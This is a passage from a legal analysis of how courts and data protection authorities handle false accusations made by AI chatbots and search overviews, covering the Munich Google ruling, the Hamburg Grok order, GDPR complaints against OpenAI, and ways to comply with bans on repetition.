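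Volokh would require providers to take only reasonable steps to stop a false accusation from recurring, and would treat those steps as enough to avoid liability for knowing defamation. A provider could then try a narrow correction without fearing that it would lose the case if the accusation recurred once, so it would have much less legal incentive to block a name completely. Volokh would also not require companies to investigate genuine disputes, such as when a model accurately repeats a credible newspaper's allegation and the person denies it.

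Volokh compares the provider to a newspaper. In one US Supreme Court case, nobody at a newspaper listened to tapes it had access to that might have cleared the man it was accusing. The court held that deliberately avoiding the truth in this way can amount to actual malice. He also compares the provider to a bookstore, which did not write the books it sells but can be liable if it keeps selling one after learning that it contains a specific libel.

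Some critics want a narrower duty. *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law*, published by the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, would hold a provider responsible only if nobody could reasonably trace the accusation to a source, the user did not steer the model towards it, and the complaint identified the exact question and answer. The last condition is reasonable, since staff need those details to investigate. The first could exclude Ashley MacIsaac's case if Google traced its summary to articles about another man with the same surname. The second is hard to apply when an employer asks whether an applicant has ever committed fraud, because the question mentions the crime but the employer wants a true answer.

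A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, largely agrees with Volokh's article but doubts that the law will help many private people. A job applicant who can prove that an employer rejected her because of a chatbot's accusation has a strong claim. But someone who hears about the accusation from a friend, and doesn't know which neighbours or colleagues have read it, would struggle to prove that it caused her any loss, even if the provider was clearly at fault. The reviewer also thinks Congress may protect AI companies from such lawsuits, as it protected internet platforms in the 1990s.

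This objection is strong because a provider that expects few successful claims has little reason to maintain Volokh's table carefully. His proposal also leaves past readers uninformed, since it only requires the company to stop the accusation from coming back. The provider's logs might identify those readers, but an accused person would normally have to sue before she could demand a search of the logs.

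## What courts and data protection authorities can order

When a provider does too little about a false accusation, the accused person can go to court or, in Europe, complain to a data protection authority. A court can award damages or ban the provider from repeating the accusation. A data protection authority can order the provider to correct or erase personal data.

| Order | What it can do for the accused person | What it leaves undone |
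|---|---|---|
| Damages | Compensate for a lost job, contract or good name | The product may go on making the accusation |
| Ban on repetition | Expose the provider to a fine whenever the accusation returns | People who have already read it learn nothing |
| Correction or erasure | Oblige the provider to put false data right, without proof of malice or financial loss | Lawyers disagree about whether this duty reaches the model's weights |

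### The record on damages

By autumn 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. No damages are known to have been awarded since then in the lawsuits by Walters, Starbuck, Keene, MacIsaac or Wolf River. Courts in other countries may have awarded damages in cases that drew less attention. The claimants in the two main German cases asked only for a ban.

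Financial loss is often hard to prove, so Starbuck and Keene both sue for defamation per se. This covers statements so damaging, such as a false accusation of a crime, that the plaintiff need not prove a specific financial loss. Adams notes that Delaware recognises this rule. Google argues that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, applies instead and requires him to give facts that show harm, but Adams refused to dismiss the case on that ground too. The rule does not guarantee damages, since Walters lost its benefit by admitting that nobody had thought less of him.

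Even a large damages award would not oblige a provider to change its product. But it would make a second lawsuit over the same accusation much easier to win, because the provider would have had notice of the accusation.

### Section 230 and words that nobody else wrote

Internet companies in the United States have a strong defence against many defamation claims. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat them as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a man writes on Facebook that his neighbour is a thief, the neighbour can sue the man but generally not Meta.

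The immunity is hard to apply to a fabricated allegation, because the provider would have to name someone else who supplied the invented crime. *Defamation by chatbot*, an undated legal commentary in the Daily Journal, found that no court had explicitly extended the immunity to the output of generative AI. It cites a case about the housing website Roommates.com, which required users to disclose protected characteristics through a drop-down menu. A federal appeals court held that the site lost its immunity because it had contributed materially to discriminatory content. A chatbot that writes an entire accusation contributes far more to the content than that menu did.

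Volokh and Bambauer also think Section 230 does not protect content that the AI itself generates. Google did not invoke Section 230 when it asked Judge Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case. It disputed damages, publication and actual malice, and accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory.

The closest ruling, in *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns scam advertisements that Meta's AI tools had helped to produce. The judge accepted that text or images chosen entirely by the tool could be Meta's own creation, even if the scammers had inspired them. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who analysed the decision, call this unprecedented. The judge decided only that the plaintiffs' allegation was plausible, and the case did not involve defamation.

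The law firm Quinn Emanuel finds that courts still apply Section 230 broadly when platforms recommend, moderate or display what users have written, while claims about AI are decided under ordinary law. A search product that shows an exact excerpt from a false blog post would therefore have a good argument for immunity. The argument is weaker if the product paraphrases the post and makes it sound more certain. It is weaker still for a conflation like the one MacIsaac alleges, where every article may be true and only the product connects them with the wrong man.

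### A Munich publisher and the word "scam"

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich banned Google from repeating several accusations against a publishing house and an affiliated company. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

According to LG München I (2026), when somebody typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", the German word for a scam. On 20 January, the AI Overview for the suggested search began with "Yes" and stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. It then described how the supposed scam worked and advised readers what to do about it. Its main source was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning did not mention the publishers.

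The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process a complaint sent to that email address and referred the lawyer to an online form. The publishers sent the complaint again through the form, but a similar overview appeared on 10 February. Google asked them for more information on 24 February. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

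Google argued that its AI Overviews, like its ordinary search results, only display other people's information. German courts usually hold a search engine liable for such results only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google said the complaints did not reveal one because they barely explained why the statements were false. It also submitted online reviews from customers complaining of undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders. Google saw no need for a ban because the disputed text no longer appeared.

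### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between companies that cause harm through their own conduct and companies that contribute to harm caused by someone else. A court can order a company in the first group to stop even if it was not at fault. The Munich judges placed Google in that group, mainly because the AI overview contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. The overview also answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and added advice. The judges held Google responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI and only Google could influence the algorithms.

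The judges accepted that a search engine cannot investigate every website it lists. But Google can compare its own summary with its source pages without contacting anybody. This is essentially the citation check that would probably have stopped the accusation against Wolf River. The judges added that people need search results to navigate the internet but can manage without an AI Overview.

They also reasoned that without direct liability for Google, nobody would be responsible for a false claim that took some research to disprove. The publishers could not demand that the linked websites withdraw an accusation those websites had never made, and Google would have to act only on obvious violations.

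The court considered whether Google's duty to check begins only when somebody complains. It did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. This leaves some doubt about whether a provider has a duty to check accusations it has not been told about.

Google's right to free expression carried little weight because an algorithm had generated the text, which did not express anybody's beliefs. Google also had to make a credible case that the most damaging factual claims were true, and reviews by unknown customers were not enough. Starbuck has to prove actual malice, whereas a German claimant can obtain a ban without showing what anybody at Google knew. This makes the German remedy far more accessible to someone with only a few screenshots.

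### Links that readers could have checked

Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the overview against the linked sources. The court answered that a false statement does not become lawful just because readers could disprove it with further research. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts hold publishers liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline.

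The overview also made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to open all the links before believing it. Durkin gave a similar answer in Keene's case.

A provider might respond by placing a warning inside every overview. That would remove one of the court's reasons but not the main one, and a hurried reader could miss the warning as easily as the links. The court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the American ruling against Walters, which relied heavily on what one experienced and suspicious user had understood.

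### The fine and the risk of repetition

The court banned eight statements about the publishing house and seven about its affiliate. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court can also order Google's managers detained for up to six months, either instead of a fine or if it cannot collect one. Any fine goes to the state, not to the publishers.

The judges refused to ban two other statements. One appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. The other was that the publishers worked with a certain debt collection firm. The judges did not consider this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. A court that examines each statement separately leaves far more of the public record intact than a name block does.

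Google's changed answer did not end the case. The company had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the accusations returned, which is how a defendant in Germany normally removes the risk of repetition. Google also said that its answers varied and that it could not rule out its algorithms producing the old ones again. *KI Flash* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, concludes that a provider cannot satisfy the court simply by switching off one answer.

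The judges' caution makes sense because an accusation can reappear in an AI Overview without anyone at Google deciding to publish it, whereas a newspaper has to decide to republish an article it has deleted.

### What the judgment means for individuals

The claimants are companies, but most of the reasoning should apply to people. The court started from the general right of personality, which German judges derive from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom. Companies have a narrower version that protects their standing as businesses and employers. An individual would rely on the same Civil Code provisions to demand a ban, and would usually have more at stake.

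Individuals can also use the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which the court could not apply because it protects only natural persons. The judges noted that, under the right of personality, people must normally tolerate true statements of fact, even harmful ones. Somebody in Sergii Grybniak's position could perhaps obtain a ban on the false claim that a court had found fraud, but not on an accurate account of the penalty he paid.

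Other German courts do not have to follow the Munich judgment. On 1 June 2026, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a dispute over AI texts that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* describes the Berlin ruling as the opposite conclusion, since the judges treated the texts as another form of search result. SKW Schwarz thinks the two rulings can be reconciled. The Berlin case concerned trademarks, and the texts largely matched the search results and linked each statement to one of them. The Munich overview made connections that no source contained, so a fabricated accusation resembles the Munich case much more closely.

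Google told The Decoder that it disagreed with the Munich judgment and planned to appeal, and said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". The judgment is not final, and no decision on an appeal has been reported. A higher court could still uphold the ban on narrower grounds, for example that Google received the complaints but did not compare the overview with its sources.

### Grok's post about Campact

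In September 2025, a Hamburg court held Elon Musk's company xAI responsible for what its chatbot, Grok, had said about Campact, a German association that runs political campaigns. On 6 August, Grok's X account had answered a user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding, and stated that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact, the claimant, denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

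In LG Hamburg (2025), the court banned xAI from repeating a claim by Grok about Campact's funding and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 per violation. The claim could damage Campact, an association that presents itself as independent, even though it did not allege a crime. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on an account it operated. It reasoned that users would not discount the post merely because an AI had written it, since Grok described its answers as based on facts. xAI had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing about Campact's funding.

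The court acted 48 days after the post and without a hearing, partly because the post was still online. Speed is a major advantage of such an injunction, but it also limits the ruling's authority. heise's *LG Hamburg* notes that xAI could challenge the order and that only a judgment in the main proceedings could set a precedent. The evidence was also unusually simple, because Grok had posted its answer publicly rather than in a private chat.

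When heise later asked whether taxes funded Campact, Grok correctly answered that they did not, which is modest evidence of a repair. Asked about the injunction, Grok also said that it adjusted its answers to comply with the law, but a chatbot's account of itself is hardly evidence of a repair.

### Accuracy, correction and erasure

Unlike defamation law, the GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, which covers almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable living person. The information does not have to be true, so a chatbot's false statement about a named person is also personal data.

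The GDPR's accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. Under Article 17, they can demand erasure in certain situations, such as when a company has processed the data unlawfully, but not when keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A company normally has one month to respond to a request and can take two more in complicated cases.

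Rectification would suit a case like Brian Hood's, where the product reversed his role, while erasure or suppression makes more sense for an invented crime. If a product has confused two people, the provider should correct the link between them and keep the accurate facts about each.

Article 19 could also help reach people who have already read the accusation. A company that corrects or erases data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If this duty covers a chatbot's users, the provider might have to send them a correction, which no provider is known to have done for a false accusation. The provider could object that searching millions of private chats would be disproportionate and would create a new privacy problem, but this objection is weaker when the accused person can supply the exact conversation.

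A data protection authority can order a company to comply, restrict its processing temporarily and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Only a court can award compensation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a claimant must show actual damage, which can include distress, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. A private person who has suffered distress but lost no income therefore has a better chance of winning a small award this way than through an American defamation suit.

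### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been charged with a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint filed by noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organisation, the chatbot answered that two of his sons, aged seven and ten, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It claimed that a court had convicted him of murdering them and of trying to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

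Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap in the story was similar to the real one. These true details made the story more dangerous, because a neighbour who recognised the family would have more reason to believe the rest. They could have come from something the model had learned about him. But many Norwegians come from Trondheim, so some may have matched by chance, and one answer isn't enough to tell which happened.

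Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. On 20 March 2025 noyb took the case to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to:

- order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it produced accurate results about him;
- temporarily restrict the processing of his data while it investigated;
- fine OpenAI.

OpenAI could carry out the temporary restriction most simply by blocking Holmen's name. This would do little harm to the public record, since few people need a chatbot's account of his life. The request for fine-tuning is much harder to fulfil, because OpenAI could not be sure of removing every version of the accusation.

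By the time of the filing, OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that searched the web. noyb wrote only that this might make ChatGPT less likely to repeat the false story, and pointed out that the original conversation still existed. noyb was right to be cautious, because ChatGPT does not search for every answer, and somebody could still spread the accusation by sharing a link to the old conversation.

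The Georgia judge in Walters's case counted OpenAI's warnings that output may be inaccurate as evidence of reasonable care, whereas noyb treats them as an admission that OpenAI cannot meet the accuracy principle. noyb's argument goes rather far, since the law requires reasonable steps, not perfection. But sending a standard reply to a man falsely accused of killing his children does not seem to be taking every reasonable step.

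The parties may first have to settle which authority is in charge. Norway applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU. A company with its main European base in one country deals mostly with that country's authority, which for OpenAI would be Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb argued that OpenAI's American company makes the important decisions and that the Dublin office, where noyb found only 22 employees on LinkedIn, mainly handles sales. It is unclear whether Norway has kept the case or passed it to Ireland, and no ruling by either authority is known.

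### A birthday that OpenAI could block but not correct

In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date in its model. It said it could block the date from answers to certain prompts, but only by also blocking other information about the complainant.

OpenAI's reply shows why the right to rectification is hard to apply to a language model. The complainant wanted ChatGPT to give a different date or respond that the date was unknown, but the company offered to remove accurate information along with the error, which would serve a public figure poorly.

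OpenAI's options have improved since then. It can have ChatGPT look up the date on a reliable page, and it can train its models to decline more often when they lack the answer. Neither method is certain to change a particular fact in the model's weights, but both could meet a duty to take reasonable steps. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland, where it was still pending in March 2025.

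### Do the weights contain personal data?

If a model's weights contain personal data, the accused person may be able to demand a change to the model itself. Otherwise, the provider may have to correct only what its product displays.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a model contains no record of a particular person, because training breaks text into tokens and leaves behind statistical relationships between them. It concluded that storing a model is not processing personal data, so the rights to correction and erasure do not apply to the weights. Those rights do apply to the questions people enter and the answers they receive. On this view, Holmen could require OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from calling him a murderer, but not to retrain the model.

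The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was less categorical. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at Ireland's request, it concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if anyone using reasonable means would be very unlikely to extract personal data about the people in the training material, either directly from the model or by asking it questions. A model that recites a private person's address from its training text would presumably fail this test.

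noyb goes further. It argues that a company which merely hides false information from users still processes it internally, so an output filter is not a correction. This is convincing for an address that the model has memorised. It is less convincing for an invented murder, which the weights may not contain at all. His home town and his three sons are better candidates for personal data in the weights than the crime is.

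The Board's test does not fit invented accusations well either, because it depends on whether people can extract training data from the model. A model could pass and still generate a false accusation of fraud against a real person. All sides agree that the GDPR covers that output. The dispute over the model itself matters more for open models such as Gemma, where thousands of developers hold copies of the weights. In the Hamburg authority's view, a developer who only stores a copy has no duties towards people who might be falsely accused, but under the Board's approach the developer might have some.

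Later rulings bear on the question only indirectly. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for one company and not for another, depending on whether each has reasonable means of identifying the person. This hardly helps a chatbot provider when the user types in a full name. Two months later, in a copyright case involving OpenAI, a German court found that a model's weights contained memorised song lyrics. The case went to appeal. If the reasoning is upheld, it will weaken the claim that weights hold only abstract relationships, although memorising existing lyrics is very different from generating an accusation that nobody had written.

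### Complying with a ban when the answers keep changing

To comply with a ban on repeating an accusation, a chatbot's provider has to stop the chatbot from making it in future answers, even in new words. A newspaper can comply with such a ban by deleting the article and telling its staff not to print the claim again.

German courts generally extend a ban to statements with the same core meaning, though they are cautious about this in cases involving speech. In a 2019 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice held that national courts may also order a platform to remove equivalent statements, provided the platform does not have to assess them independently. Google could therefore hardly avoid the Munich ban by replacing "subscription trap" with "hidden subscription". But a new accusation, such as tax evasion, would probably require a new order. This would seriously limit the protection a ban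 gives somebody like Starbuck, whose supposed crimes changed from one answer to the next.

The scope of an order can also depend on the product. The Munich order refers to the statements as they appeared in AI Overviews, so it may not cover the same accusation in the Gemini chatbot. An accused person therefore has reason to ask the court for an order that covers every product through which the provider could repeat the claim.

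The provider can comply by checking each draft answer that mentions the claimant against a list of banned accusations, much as Volokh proposes. The check has to compare meanings, since a search for exact phrases would miss most variants. It should also distinguish the accusation from a denial. When the check finds a match, the product can remove the sentence or show ordinary search results instead.

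Suppose Google shows 20,000 overviews a year about a publisher, and one in 500 contains a banned accusation. That would be 40 violations a year, with a theoretical maximum of €10 million in fines. A check that catches 95% of them would leave two violations and a maximum of €500,000. German courts impose these fines only on a defendant who was at fault. A company would have a reasonable defence for an occasional violation if it had tested its filter, monitored the results and acted on new complaints, but not if it had waited for the claimant to report each new version.

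Somebody also has to notice the violation. The Munich publishers proved their case with emailed copies of two overviews and a printout of a results page. Anybody can repeat a Google search, but an employer may read an accusation in a private chat without the accused person ever learning of it. Courts could reduce this problem by requiring the provider to test its product regularly and report the results, including the number of queries. The orders from Munich and Hamburg do not require this.

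A strict ban can also encourage a provider to withhold too much. Google's safest course would be to show no overview for any search that includes the publisher's name. Readers would lose a summary of its books and magazines but keep the ordinary results, including the genuine complaints on review sites. Losing the overview would do much less damage to the public record than a name block in a chatbot, where the user may get no answer at all.

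Google's later overviews distinguished the publisher from the dubious company, which kept more information available and would help a customer who had read the earlier accusation and came back to check. But they also put the publisher's name beside the word "dubious" again, so a small error in the next version could violate the ban.
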